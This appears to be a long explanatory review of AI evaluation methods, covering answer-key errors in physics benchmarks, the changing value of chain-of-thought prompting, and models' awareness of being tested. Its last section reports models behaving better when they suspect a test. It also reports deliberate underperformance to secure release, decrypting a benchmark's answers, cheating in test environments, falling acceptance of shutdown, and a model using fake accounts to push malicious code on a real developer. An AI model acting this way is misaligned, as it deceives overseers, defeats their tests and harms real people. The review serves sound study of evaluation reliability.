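With 6% of the answer key wrong, a model that gets half the questions right scores 47%. About one in 18 of the answers marked wrong is really correct, which hardly matters. A model that gets 98% right scores 92%, but three-quarters of its answers marked wrong are really correct, so a key that was good enough for the first model is not good enough for the second.

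Physics benchmarks had reached this point by September 2026. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked physicists to review questions from six of them. On the three that draw on existing exercises and exams, the reviewers examined 152 cases that had been marked wrong and blamed the model for only four. The rest came from faulty questions, keys or marking software. On one problem about the tension in a rope, the software gave the model no credit for answering $P/(3\sqrt{6})$, which equals the key's $\sqrt{6}P/18$.

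The other three benchmarks use original questions from experts. These are GPT-5.6 Sol's scores on them, averaged over several attempts at each question:

| Benchmark | Questions before | Score before | Questions after | Score after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Physics part of Humanity's Last Exam | 202 | 47.3 | 116 | 78.7 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 | 61.0 | 49 | 87.2 |
| CritPt | 70 | 32.3 | 54 | 87.5 |

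Some of the rises are more informative than others. On Humanity's Last Exam, the reviewers looked only at questions where every attempt in an earlier run had been marked wrong. Dropping 86 questions on which a model scores zero would raise its score from 47.3% to about 82% without changing the marking of any answer. That is a fair correction if the questions are faulty, but nobody looked as hard for faults in the questions the model had passed. CMT-Benchmark gives the cleanest comparison because 49 of its 50 questions remained, 29 of them after repairs.

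Most of the change in the model's CritPt score came from how its answers were marked. The reviewers had no access to the official solutions, so they derived their own. The model already scored 82.6% on 56 of the original questions before anyone corrected the wording.

Bad marking also distorted comparisons between models. On CritPt, the corrections increased GPT-5.6 Sol's lead over Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro from 15 points to 33. On PHYBench, one of the three benchmarks based on existing material, they erased Gemini's 20-point lead and left the two models level. The marking software had apparently penalised the way GPT-5.6 Sol wrote its formulas.

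These errors can undermine an inability argument by making a model look less capable than it is. If a quarter of the key is wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores only 75% and never reaches a danger threshold of 80%. Checking only the answers marked wrong fixes that problem but misses cases where the model and the key make the same mistake. Chandra and colleagues report that some of their experts used AI tools to solve the problems, which makes shared mistakes more likely. A tester should also have someone re-derive a random sample of the answers marked right, without seeing the key or the model's work.

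### Marking without a key

Unsolved problems have no answer key. *OpenProblemBench* (2026) has several evaluators judge each attempt at its 82 open questions in mathematics and theoretical physics. Astra had the highest solve rate with every evaluator. But the evaluators may make the same errors, so their agreement doesn't show how often they are wrong.

A pair of judges that agrees more often can be less trustworthy, because the judges may be making the same errors. If two judges each get 10% of their yes-or-no verdicts wrong and their errors are independent, they agree 82% of the time and are both wrong on 1% of the answers. If they make exactly the same errors, they always agree, but they are both wrong on 10%.

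*OpenProblemBench* recommends formal proofs, constructions that a computer can run, and repeated calculations as further support. These work because a tester can check a proof or run a program without knowing the answer beforehand. Many of the abilities that worry safety testers can't be checked this way. For example, the surest way to find out whether a laboratory protocol works is to carry it out, which testers must not do if the protocol is dangerous.

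## Step-by-step prompting, from large gains to losses (2022 to 2026)

Researchers have used school arithmetic, which is much easier to mark than a laboratory protocol, to test step-by-step prompting on several generations of models. This elicitation method gets a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. In 2022 it tripled the scores of some large models. By 2025 one version of it was lowering the scores of some newer models, and OpenAI was advising customers not to use it with its reasoning models.

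### Three prompts for the same question

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, illustrate the method with a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. A tester can ask how many apples it has now in several ways:

| Prompt | What the tester adds to the question |
|---|---|
| Plain examples | Another problem, about a man who has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3, with only its answer, 11 |
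| Worked examples | The same problem with its solution: 2 cans of 3 balls make 6, and 5 + 6 = 11 |
| Step-by-step instruction | No examples, just the sentence "Let's think step by step" |

In the paper's illustration, the model answered 27 after the plain example. After the worked example, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9.

Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) introduced the instruction a few months later in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*. They prompted the model twice. The first prompt had the model write out its reasoning, and the second included that reasoning followed by a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer is", so that the model would give an answer short enough to mark.

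### Large gains for large models

Wei and colleagues compared eight plain examples with eight worked ones on GSM8K, the school mathematics problems from the brevity experiment. LaMDA is another family of Google models, and the GPT sizes are the researchers' best guess.

| Model | Parameters | Plain examples | Worked examples | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9 | 4.1 | −0.8 |
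| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6 | 29.9 | +20.3 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9 | 56.9 | +39.0 |
| LaMDA | 8 billion | 3.2 | 1.6 | −1.6 |
| LaMDA | 68 billion | 5.7 | 8.2 | +2.5 |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5 | 14.3 | +7.8 |
| InstructGPT | 6.7 billion | 4.0 | 2.4 | −1.6 |
| InstructGPT | 175 billion | 15.6 | 46.9 | +31.3 |

Wei and colleagues concluded that step-by-step prompting helps only at around 100 billion parameters and hurts most models below 10 billion. The small models wrote fluent but illogical reasoning, and often didn't reach an answer that the scoring program could read.

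Even in 2022, model size didn't fully explain the gains from step-by-step prompting. PaLM gained 20 points at 62 billion parameters, while LaMDA gained 2.5 at 68 billion. The comparison between InstructGPT models doesn't isolate the effect of size either, because OpenAI had fine-tuned the largest model on newer data than the others, as Kojima and colleagues point out.

The largest LaMDA model was also used to test why the method works. It scored 6.4% when the examples had a row of dots in place of the reasoning, and 6.1% when they gave the reasoning after the answer. Both scores are about the same as with plain examples, so the model seems to have needed to write the actual steps before the answer.

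Writing good examples took some skill. Two of the researchers failed to write worked examples that would get a model to reverse a list of five items. A third wrote examples that got the model to do it perfectly. Without the third, the team might have reported that the model couldn't do the task.

The instruction worked nearly as well as the examples and took much less work to write. Kojima and colleagues found that the largest InstructGPT model scored 10.4% on GSM8K with the question alone, 40.7% with the instruction and 48.7% with eight worked examples.

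Outside mathematics the results were weaker, and some of the gains came from formatting. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, the instruction raised accuracy from 12.7% to 54.8%. But when Kojima and colleagues used a different phrase to extract the answer, accuracy was 54.3% without the instruction and 52.3% with it. In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than 100 papers and ran 14 models on 20 datasets. They found that chain of thought (CoT) had large benefits mainly on mathematics and logic.

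### Worked examples stop helping

*Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested worked examples on newer open models, including Qwen2.5 in sizes from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Every prompt told the model to reason step by step, so the experiments tested what the examples add to that instruction.

Once the researchers fixed the standard scoring program for GSM8K, the instruction alone did as well as or better than the examples on most of the newer models. The program had taken the last number in a response as the answer, while the instruction was to put the answer in a box. The examples had seemed to help because they led the models to finish in a way the program could read. Replacing half of the tokens in the examples with "XXX" also usually made little difference.

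Llama-3.1-8B scored almost the same on GSM8K with and without examples, but again some individual answers changed. Of the 1,319 problems, it failed 91 both ways, 92 only without examples and 91 only with them. A tester who counted a problem as solved when either prompt worked would report about 93% instead of 86%, though some of that gain comes from having two tries.

Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* that including examples in the prompt could substantially lower scores. They tested three models from 2024 on GSM8K and averaged the results over ten runs. Where they tried several numbers of examples or several ways of extracting the answer, the table gives the best score.

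| Prompt | Mathstral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Question alone | 83.8 | 88.6 | 67.3 |
| Step-by-step instruction | 86.1 | 90.9 | 81.4 |
| Worked examples from the dataset | 74.2 | 87.6 | 80.3 |
| Worked examples the model wrote itself, using the instruction | 85.5 | 91.6 | 84.4 |

Compared with the question alone, adding the dataset's examples lowered the score of Mathstral, which Mistral tuned for mathematics, by almost 10 points. It lowered Qwen's score by 1 point and raised Llama's by 13. (The paper's text reports a loss of about 5 points for Qwen, but that figure leaves out Qwen's best result with examples.) The instruction still helped all three models, by 14 points for Llama but only 2.3 for each of the others.

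The scoring method could also have hidden all this. With one example in the prompt, the same Qwen solutions scored 3.0% when a program looked for the dataset's answer format and 86.9% when the researchers asked the model to restate its final answer. With 16 examples, the first score rose to 81.1% and the second fell to 84.5%. A tester who saw only the first set of scores would conclude that the examples improved Qwen's reasoning, when they mostly taught it to put its answer in the expected format.

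Other studies also found lower mathematics scores when models were given examples. In *TEMPER* (2026), instruction-tuned open models averaged 80.9% on GSM8K with an instruction and 74.9% with worked examples. In *DeepSEA* (2026), a benchmark for Southeast Asian languages, three examples lowered scores on mathematics and science but helped most models answer questions and summarise texts. Those examples gave answers without reasoning, which may have discouraged the models from writing out their own.

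### Guidance and distraction

Pushkin and colleagues explain the losses as a trade-off. Examples guide a model by demonstrating that it should work in steps. They also distract it, because it has to adapt to someone else's style and follow a set format while solving the problem. The benefit of the examples for model $m$ is then

$$B(m) = \text{guidance}(m) - \text{distraction}(m)$$

and it turns negative once the guidance is worth less than the distraction costs.

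One problem in the paper, about mixing fruit drinks, shows the difference between the models. Given only the question, Llama began with a wrong answer, reached the right one partway through its explanation, and then returned to the wrong one. A demonstration could help a model like that a lot. Mathstral worked through the same problem in six orderly steps without being prompted to, so a demonstration could add little.

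The best evidence for this account comes from giving Mathstral its own solutions as examples. When it had written those solutions without any instruction, it scored up to 83.6%, almost the same as with the question alone. So examples themselves do little harm, and most of the damage seems to come from the unfamiliar style. But nobody has measured guidance and distraction separately, so we can't use the account to predict which model will be the first to score lower with a given set of examples.

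Pushkin and colleagues also warn about baselines. Developers often report a new model's score with worked examples, and researchers then compare their own techniques with that score. Mathstral scores about 74% with worked examples but 83.8% with the question alone. A technique that scored 84% would therefore look ten points better than the standard method, although it would barely improve on asking the question alone. A safety evaluator who used only worked examples would have an elicitation gap of at least 12 points, since Mathstral scores 86.1% with the instruction.

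### Reasoning models

None of those three is a reasoning model like o3 or DeepSeek-R1. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), its developers trained the model on thousands of examples of written thinking and then used reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning. OpenAI changed its advice for models like these. The Decoder reported that OpenAI told users of its reasoning models to avoid the phrase "think step by step" and to start without examples. VentureBeat quoted OpenAI's documentation for o1, its first reasoning model, as saying that such techniques "can sometimes hinder" performance. Some experimental evidence supports this advice. In *Absurd World* (2026), which sets ordinary problems in absurd versions of the real world, a version of DeepSeek-R1 fell from a perfect score to between 88% and 98% when the researchers added examples.

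Salah and Muneer (2026), in *Temperature-Dependent Performance of Prompting Strategies in Extended Reasoning Large Language Models*, cite a 2025 report by Meincke and colleagues as finding that step-by-step prompts bring reasoning models minimal benefit. They then asked whether this depends on temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. They gave xAI's Grok-4.1 39 olympiad-level problems at four temperatures, with and without the instruction to solve the problem step by step. These are the numbers of problems it solved with its built-in thinking switched on:

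| Temperature | Question alone | Step-by-step instruction |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0 | 21 | 21 |
| 0.4 | 23 | 21 |
| 0.7 | 23 | 20 |
| 1.0 | 20 | 23 |
| Total out of 156 | 87 | 85 |

Salah and Muneer conclude that the best prompt depends on the temperature, and recommend the plain question at moderate temperatures. The differences between the prompts are too small to support this. The largest is 7.7 percentage points, while the standard error of a score near 55% is about 8 points, because the model answered each of the 39 problems once per setting.

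The paper's data are much more convincing about the effect of thinking itself. Across both prompts and all temperatures, the model succeeded in 23 of 312 attempts with thinking off and 172 with it on. The paper also reports that the benefit of thinking rises from 6-fold at temperature 0 to 14.3-fold at temperature 1, but this is because the score without thinking fell from 7 to 3 out of 78. The score with thinking was almost the same at both temperatures (42 and 43).

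Examples can still help recent models when a task depends on information that reasoning can't supply. In *TextReasoningBench* (2026), four examples improved OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at sorting texts into categories, typically by 1% to 3%, and often improved the much smaller Qwen3-8B by more than 10%. GPT-5.2 gained most on subjective tasks such as detecting sarcasm, perhaps because the examples showed how the data's labellers had judged borderline cases.

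### Thinking time as an elicitation setting

With reasoning models, the tester usually chooses how long the model thinks rather than whether it thinks. The evaluation protocol should specify this choice along with the prompt. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) warns that scores are hard to compare when researchers omit it from the protocol. The paper also distinguishes lengthening one chain of thought from generating many answers and voting on them, because the two methods can fail in different ways.

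Gema and colleagues built tasks on which more thinking lowers a model's scores, although it usually helps. In the controlled set-up, they asked the model for a given amount of thinking. In the natural set-up, they let the model decide how much to think, collected five answers to each question and compared the shortest with the longest.

In the simplest task, the model reads that it has two fruits, such as an apple and an orange, along with irrelevant mathematics or computer code, and must say how many fruits it has. The answer is always two. Claude Opus 4 got nearly everything right without thinking. With long thinking, its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% with the mathematics and to about 80% with the code. Its reasoning often came close to the simple answer and then returned to the irrelevant details. OpenAI's o3 was steadier, and in the controlled set-up it improved with the code as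 it thought longer.

But o3 had trouble with trivial questions worded like famous paradoxes. One mentions the chance that two people in a room share a birthday, then asks how many rooms there are. Adding irrelevant material to these questions made o3 more accurate, apparently because the paradox became harder to recognise and it stopped trying to solve it.

Another task was to predict students' grades from their habits. Study time is the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73. As Claude Opus 4 thought longer, its predictions relied less on study time and more on sleep and stress, and its errors grew. Giving it eight or 16 examples of real students largely fixed this. Examples had come to hurt performance in arithmetic, but they helped here because they contained facts about these students that the model could not have worked out by thinking.

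On logic puzzles with many clues, all nine models did worse in their longer answers in the natural set-up. The controlled results were mixed.

That difference matters because the natural set-up can't show whether thinking for too long leads a model into error or a model thinks for longer once it has already gone wrong. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on the counting task with five pieces of irrelevant mathematics fell from 70% in its shortest answers to 30% in its longest, but it showed no such fall when the researchers set the amount of thinking. The controlled results for Claude Opus 4 are better evidence that longer thinking itself does harm.

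Gema and colleagues had to design new tasks because longer thinking did little harm on the Inverse Scaling Prize tasks or standard arithmetic tests. A test set that reveals failures from one kind of scaling can therefore miss failures from another.

They also ran 15 tests of safety-related tendencies, most of which showed little or no trend. The clearest exception was a set of questions about being switched off. As thinking increased, the share of Claude Sonnet 4's answers that accepted being switched off fell from 60% to 47%, while o3's share rose slightly, from 72% to 76%. An evaluator who tested Claude Sonnet 4 only with short thinking would have found it more accepting of being switched off than it is when users let it think for longer.

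Later work partly disputes how general these declines are. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) objects that earlier studies relied on older reasoning models and ignored differences between them. It argues that some post-training methods produce models that can sustain and benefit from long reasoning on hard problems, while others produce models that do better with short reasoning. *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) still describes accuracy rising with reasoning length, then falling as the model begins to repeat itself. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) concludes that length itself doesn't improve results, and that extra reasoning works best when it explores different approaches and there is a reliable way to choose between them.

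No one seems to have published reruns of these tasks on the leading models of late 2026. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that the best setting can depend on the rest of the protocol as well as on the model. For a capability test, it is safest to try several thinking times and report the best score. For a test of tendency, the evaluator needs results at every setting users can choose.

### Size or training?

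Model size probably explains much of the rise of step-by-step prompting. In the PaLM family, which offers the cleanest comparison by size, worked examples slightly lowered the smallest model's score but raised the largest model's by 39 points.

The decline looks more like an effect of training than of model size. Cheng and colleagues found that worked examples still helped the older LLaMA2-7B and Qwen-7B but not the newer Qwen2.5-1.5B, which is less than a quarter of their size. They suggest that newer models have seen so much step-by-step reasoning in training that they no longer need a demonstration. The three models in Pushkin and colleagues' study are almost the same size, yet the effect of examples ranged from a loss of almost 10 points to a gain of 13.

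Model size still matters, since examples also helped the recent LLaMA3.2-1B but not the 3-billion-parameter version. Testing the old prompts on a large, recent base model would be cleaner, but Cheng and colleagues used only instruction-tuned models, because the base models they tried often repeated themselves or ignored instructions. Even a test on a base model might be inconclusive, because its pre-training text may already contain a great deal of worked reasoning.

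An evaluator in 2022 could not have predicted the decline by extending the trend. A straight line through the three PaLM results, plotted against the logarithm of model size, predicts that worked examples would add about 61 points for a model ten times larger than the biggest PaLM. A gain that large is possible only if the model scores below 40% without the examples. The gain could not keep growing indefinitely because scores cannot exceed 100%, but nothing in the three results indicates that it would turn negative rather than just shrink as scores approached that limit.

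A better warning sign is whether the model already does what the method asks for. Mathstral already answered plain questions in steps, so anyone who read a few of its answers could have guessed that a demonstration would add little. The same check should work for other methods that developers may later build into training, such as prompts to make a plan, check an answer or take notes. However, evaluators can't use it to predict whether an outdated method will be harmless or harmful. In arithmetic, the gain from the one-sentence instruction shrank to about 2 points on the stronger models, while the long prompts full of someone else's solutions lowered scores.

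## Behaviour tests when models can tell they are being tested (2025 and 2026)

A test of a model's tendencies is useful only if the model behaves in the test as it does in ordinary use. A model can treat the two differently only if it can tell them apart, and many current models can, at least some of the time. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness.

Awareness of being tested can distort capability tests too. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised a test of web research and decrypted the test's answers. This inflates a capability score, which is usually a safer error than making a dangerous model look safe, as awareness can do in a test of tendency.

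Suppose a model recognises a share $a_T$ of tests as tests, and mistakes a share $a_U$ of ordinary conversations for tests. It misbehaves at rate $b_1$ when it thinks it is in a test and at rate $b_0$ when it doesn't. If the test and real use are otherwise alike, then

$$\text{measured rate} - \text{real rate} = (a_T - a_U)(b_1 - b_0)$$

A model might recognise 80% of tests, mistake 5% of ordinary conversations for tests, and misbehave 1% of the time when it suspects a test and 10% of the time otherwise. Its misbehaviour rate would then be 2.8% in tests and 9.55% in ordinary conversations.

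The error is zero if the model suspects a test equally often in both settings, or if its suspicions don't affect what it does. Running more tests doesn't reduce the error, for the same reason that asking more questions didn't make up for a badly chosen prompt.

### Stated, internal and influential awareness

The simplest way to look for test awareness is to read the model's chain of thought. OpenAI's o3 sometimes wrote remarks such as "This looks like a test of alignment". Counting such remarks gives the rate of stated awareness, but it misses cases where a model recognises a test and doesn't mention it.

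Researchers can also use a probe, a simple calculation on the model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text). A probe may detect information about whether a prompt comes from a test even when the model writes nothing about being tested.

Neither method shows whether awareness changes behaviour. To find out, researchers have to change what the model believes about being tested while keeping the task the same, then compare its behaviour.

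In OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Schoen and Nitishinskaya study metagaming, which they define as reasoning about grading or oversight that isn't part of the scenario, whether or not the model has decided that it is in a test. In one case, a model was instructed not to use code for a calculation. It considered using code anyway, but decided against it because someone might inspect its actions.

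### What a probe's score measures

The dispute over whether larger models are more aware rests mostly on probes. Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, built theirs like this:

1. Take 203 questions such as "Are you aware you're undergoing an LLM evaluation?", each with one answer that fits a test and one that fits ordinary use.
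2. At each layer of the network, average the activations for each kind of answer and subtract one average from the other. The difference is a direction in the space of activations.
3. Run the model on 400 different prompts, some from tests and some from ordinary use, and measure how far its activations point in that direction.
4. Calculate how well these scores separate the two kinds of prompt.

The last step uses the AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen test prompt higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The researchers plot the distance from 0.5 because a value near 0 means the probe separates the prompts as well as it would with a value near 1, but in the opposite order.

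A high score means a simple calculation can separate the two sets of prompts somewhere in the network. The model may not use that information. If the two sets also differ in layout or subject, the probe may be detecting that difference instead.

Chaudhary and colleagues report the result from the best layer of each model, which also slightly favours larger models. With 200 prompts of each kind, the AUROC of a probe that detects nothing typically differs from 0.5 by about 0.03, and the best of several dozen layers will usually differ by more. Larger models tend to have more layers, so they have more chances to appear aware by luck.

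### Does awareness grow with size?

Chaudhary and colleagues conclude that it does. They describe 15 models from four families, with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters, whose distance from 0.5 follows a power law:

$$|\text{AUROC} - 0.5| = kN^{\beta}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $k$ and $\beta$ are positive constants. They say this makes it possible to forecast deceptive behaviour in larger models.

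The evidence is much too limited for that. The paper lists only ten models in the four families, and only one family, Google's Gemma 3, has more than two sizes. It plots a smoothed trend line without giving an exponent. The distance can't exceed 0.5, so any rising power law must fail at some size. For GPT-OSS-20B, the choice of chat template (the markers around each message) substantially changed the probe's best score, even though the model's size stayed the same.

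They also excluded Qwen 2.5, a family of models from Alibaba, because its models might have seen test data in training. According to the paper's appendix, Qwen's scores did not rise with model size. Excluding Qwen was reasonable if its models had seen the test data, but otherwise it makes the trend look more general than it is.

In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) checked whether models had memorised the 400 prompts. Given the first 60% of a prompt, Qwen models reproduced the rest no better than other models. The prompts were also harder for all the models to predict than similar ones, whereas memorised prompts should be easier. This makes simple memorisation unlikely, although the models may still have been trained on a lot of text about AI testing in general.

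Manek then measured 11 models from three families with a very similar probe and separately asked each model whether each prompt came from a test or from real use. The table shows the depth at which the probe worked best, on a scale from 0 at the start of the network to 1 at the end.

| Model | Best AUROC | Depth of best layer | Correct when asked |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5B | 0.711 | 0.33 | 56% |
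| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B | 0.791 | 0.96 | 49% |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B | 0.792 | 0.97 | 48% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | 0.690 | 0.56 | 59% |
| Qwen 2.5, 14B | 0.754 | 0.02 | 62% |
| Qwen 2.5, 32B | 0.730 | 0.03 | 59% |
| Gemma 2, 2B | 0.756 | 0.89 | 77% |
| Gemma 2, 9B | 0.660 | 0.98 | 61% |
| Gemma 2, 27B | 0.586 | 0.30 | 51% |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 0.873 | 0.38 | 51% |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 0.694 | 0.43 | 52% |

Each AUROC has a standard error of roughly 0.025, so the difference between the two largest Qwen models could easily be chance. Gemma 2's decline is too large to be chance, and the drop from the 3- to the 7-billion-parameter Qwen is probably too large as well. There is no sign of a common upward trend.

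The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Qwen 2.5 is the only family both tested, and neither found a steady rise in the probe's signal with size there. Manek criticises the earlier study for having only one or two sizes per family, but it had five sizes of Gemma 3. The signal may well rise with size in Gemma 3 and fall in Gemma 2. The evidence doesn't support a single law for all families.

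The internal signal also predicted poorly what the models said. The smallest Llama had the highest AUROC, but when asked, it did no better than guessing and gave a usable answer to only 60% of the prompts.

Manek's other main finding is that in Qwen and Gemma the best layer moved towards the start of the network as model size increased. Manek tentatively suggests this means larger models represent the difference more abstractly. But a signal in early layers could also come from something superficial, such as a multiple-choice layout, that takes little processing to detect.

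In *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, Singh and Chaudhary (2026) studied which clues models use to tell tests from real use. They asked six models with 1 to 14 billion parameters to classify prompts as one or the other and explain why, then had a larger model sort the explanations. In models below 5 billion parameters, more than 90% of the explanations concerned layout or artificial-looking details. At around 12 billion, that share fell to about 60%, and about 35% of explanations involved recognising a known benchmark or working out the purpose of the prompt.

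A stated explanation may not be the real one, so the researchers also estimated how much each token contributed to the classification. The top 5% of tokens accounted for about 70% of the signal in the smaller Phi-3 model and about 45% in the larger one. This fits the account but comes from only two models. One dataset also compared school mathematics problems with real chat messages, so layout was bound to be a useful clue.

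If they are right, an evaluator who disguises a test by changing its layout may fool a small model but not a larger one. But the largest model in these studies had only 70 billion parameters, so the results provide little evidence about how size affects the leading models of late 2026.

### Awareness that grows during training

Stated awareness can rise while a model's size stays the same. Schoen and Nitishinskaya examined the part of o3's training, before any safety training, in which OpenAI used reinforcement learning to improve the model's capabilities. On tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend), the share of runs in which the model wrote that its alignment was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%. None of the training tasks were alignment tests. On capability tests the share stayed at zero, so the model wasn't calling everything an alignment test.

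Longer reasoning doesn't explain the broader rise in metagaming either. In one scenario that tempts the model to falsify a log, the share of runs with metagaming rose steadily while the reasoning stayed about the same length.

OpenAI's later training had opposite effects in two scenarios. In the log scenario, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of runs between the end of capability training and the released model, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. In a scenario where the model learns that a high score would prevent its release, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and deliberate underperformance rose from 1.7% to 10.8%.

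The first result may be a success, or the model may have learned to stop writing down its thoughts about the grader. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say they cannot yet tell which. A fall in stated awareness therefore doesn't by itself make a test more trustworthy.

### Which way awareness changes behaviour

Safety researchers mostly worry that a model behaves better when it suspects a test. Marius Hobbhahn (2025) of Apollo Research, which worked with OpenAI on o3, reported in a talk, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, that removing awareness of being tested increased covert harmful behaviour and adding it reduced such behaviour. Some of the training meant to make o3 better aligned had also at least doubled its awareness, so part of the improvement after training may come from recognising more tests. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, and the UK AI Security Institute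 (AISI) state the concern in the title of their joint paper, *Verbalized Eval Awareness Inflates Measured Safety*.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested two Anthropic models in an environment that tempts them to cheat. In some runs, the prompt began "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." Claude Fable 5.1 cheated in 57% of runs without this sentence and 53% with it. For Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, the rate fell from 34% to 7%. The experiment took only a couple of days and covers one environment, and peralice calls the result very tentative. Still, a method check on Fable 5.1 would have suggested that telling the model about the test makes little difference, which would have been badly wrong for Fable 5.2.

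But awareness can also make a model look less safe than it is. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' decisions in OpenAI's safety tests with similar decisions in real use. In the tests, an agent comes across a warning, restriction or obstacle during a long task. All six models did worse in the tests than in real use. The gap was largest in the models that most often misidentified what the test was for, for example by mistaking a test of caution for a test of persistence.

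Hsu and Arnesen then changed the prompts. Telling a model only that it was being tested had no significant effect. Telling it the correct objective raised its success rate substantially, and telling it a wrong objective lowered the rate.

This may explain why one sentence had such a large effect on Fable 5.2. The sentence mentions a benchmark and also gives the objective, which is to measure the agent's behaviour. A sentence saying only that a test was under way might have had a much smaller effect.

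A mistaken belief about a test can itself be dangerous. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test at AISI, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation. The model often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model wrote that the situation was simulated. That seems right, since a model that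 can persuade itself that real people are simulated could do the same in real use.

Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in this investigation. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether improved training or awareness of the test explains this. A low measured rate could mean that $b_0$ is low or that $a_T$ is high, and the test result alone can't distinguish these two explanations.

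### When almost every run is suspect

In December 2026, AISI published results from a test of a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2. The model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

A model that considers whether it is being tested doesn't necessarily believe that it is, and a cautious model might consider this in real use too. The number therefore doesn't measure how much the result is distorted. Discarding the runs where the model mentions a test wouldn't fix the problem, because only 20 of 500 runs would remain. Even if none of those 20 contained bad behaviour, the true rate could be as high as 14%, using the usual 95% confidence limit. The 20 might also be unrepresentative, and the model might have recognised some of them as tests without saying so.

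Anthropic's own measure looks for awareness of being tested that influences a model's decisions. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal state reviewed transcripts of Anthropic's behaviour tests, and a judge model scored the findings. The findings linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32%, 35% and 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) argues that this measure is still not enough.

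cheema's complaint is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how those choices would have differed without the awareness. A figure of 43% is alarming if awareness turned serious misbehaviour into good behaviour, but much less so if it only made the model add a remark about the test. Someone deciding how far to trust the results needs an estimate of $b_1 - b_0$, and a count of aware runs doesn't provide one.

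Neo Research found that the Chinese models Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, like some models from American companies, can tell when they are in a test (reported in Constantin, 2026, *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*).

### More realistic scenarios

The obvious response is to make tests look more like real use, which lowers $a_T$. Petri, Anthropic's open-source testing tool, uses one model to play the user and simulate the environment of the model being tested. Evaluators extended it for coding agents, then showed four models transcripts from both real coding work and the test software. All four, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, performed close to chance at telling them apart.

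But those transcripts covered ordinary coding tasks. A test of tendency usually also needs a temptation, such as an unguarded password or a threat to switch the model off, and the model may recognise the test from that temptation. The four models also date from 2025, so the result doesn't validate the method for Mythos 5.2.

### Replaying real conversations

Another approach uses real conversations instead of imitations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took anonymised ChatGPT conversations with an existing model, cut each off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. They counted misbehaviour in the replies to forecast how the new model would behave after release, and later compared the forecasts with what happened.

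To measure the model's awareness of being tested, separate copies of GPT-5.2 classified its transcripts as test or real use. The table also gives the share of transcripts in which the model's reasoning contained metagaming.

| Source of the transcripts | Classified as a test | Metagaming |
|---|---:|---:|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.076% |
| Traditional tests of scheming | 99.99% | 61.87% |
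| Traditional tests of reward hacking | 100% | 76.03% |

(Scheming is covertly pursuing aims that the developer doesn't share, and reward hacking is getting a high score without doing the task as intended.)

In the worst case, GPT-5.2 acts on every such classification and never misbehaves when it suspects a test. According to the equation, the traditional tests would then hide almost all of its misbehaviour. In the replayed conversations, the measured rate would be off by less than 1% of its true value, because $a_T$ and $a_U$ differ by only 0.26 percentage points.

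In 13 cases, the frequency of a kind of disallowed content changed by at least half between models. Replay predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, while prompts that OpenAI had chosen because they had caused trouble before predicted it in 7. But overall, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming that each kind of misbehaviour would stay as common as in the previous model.

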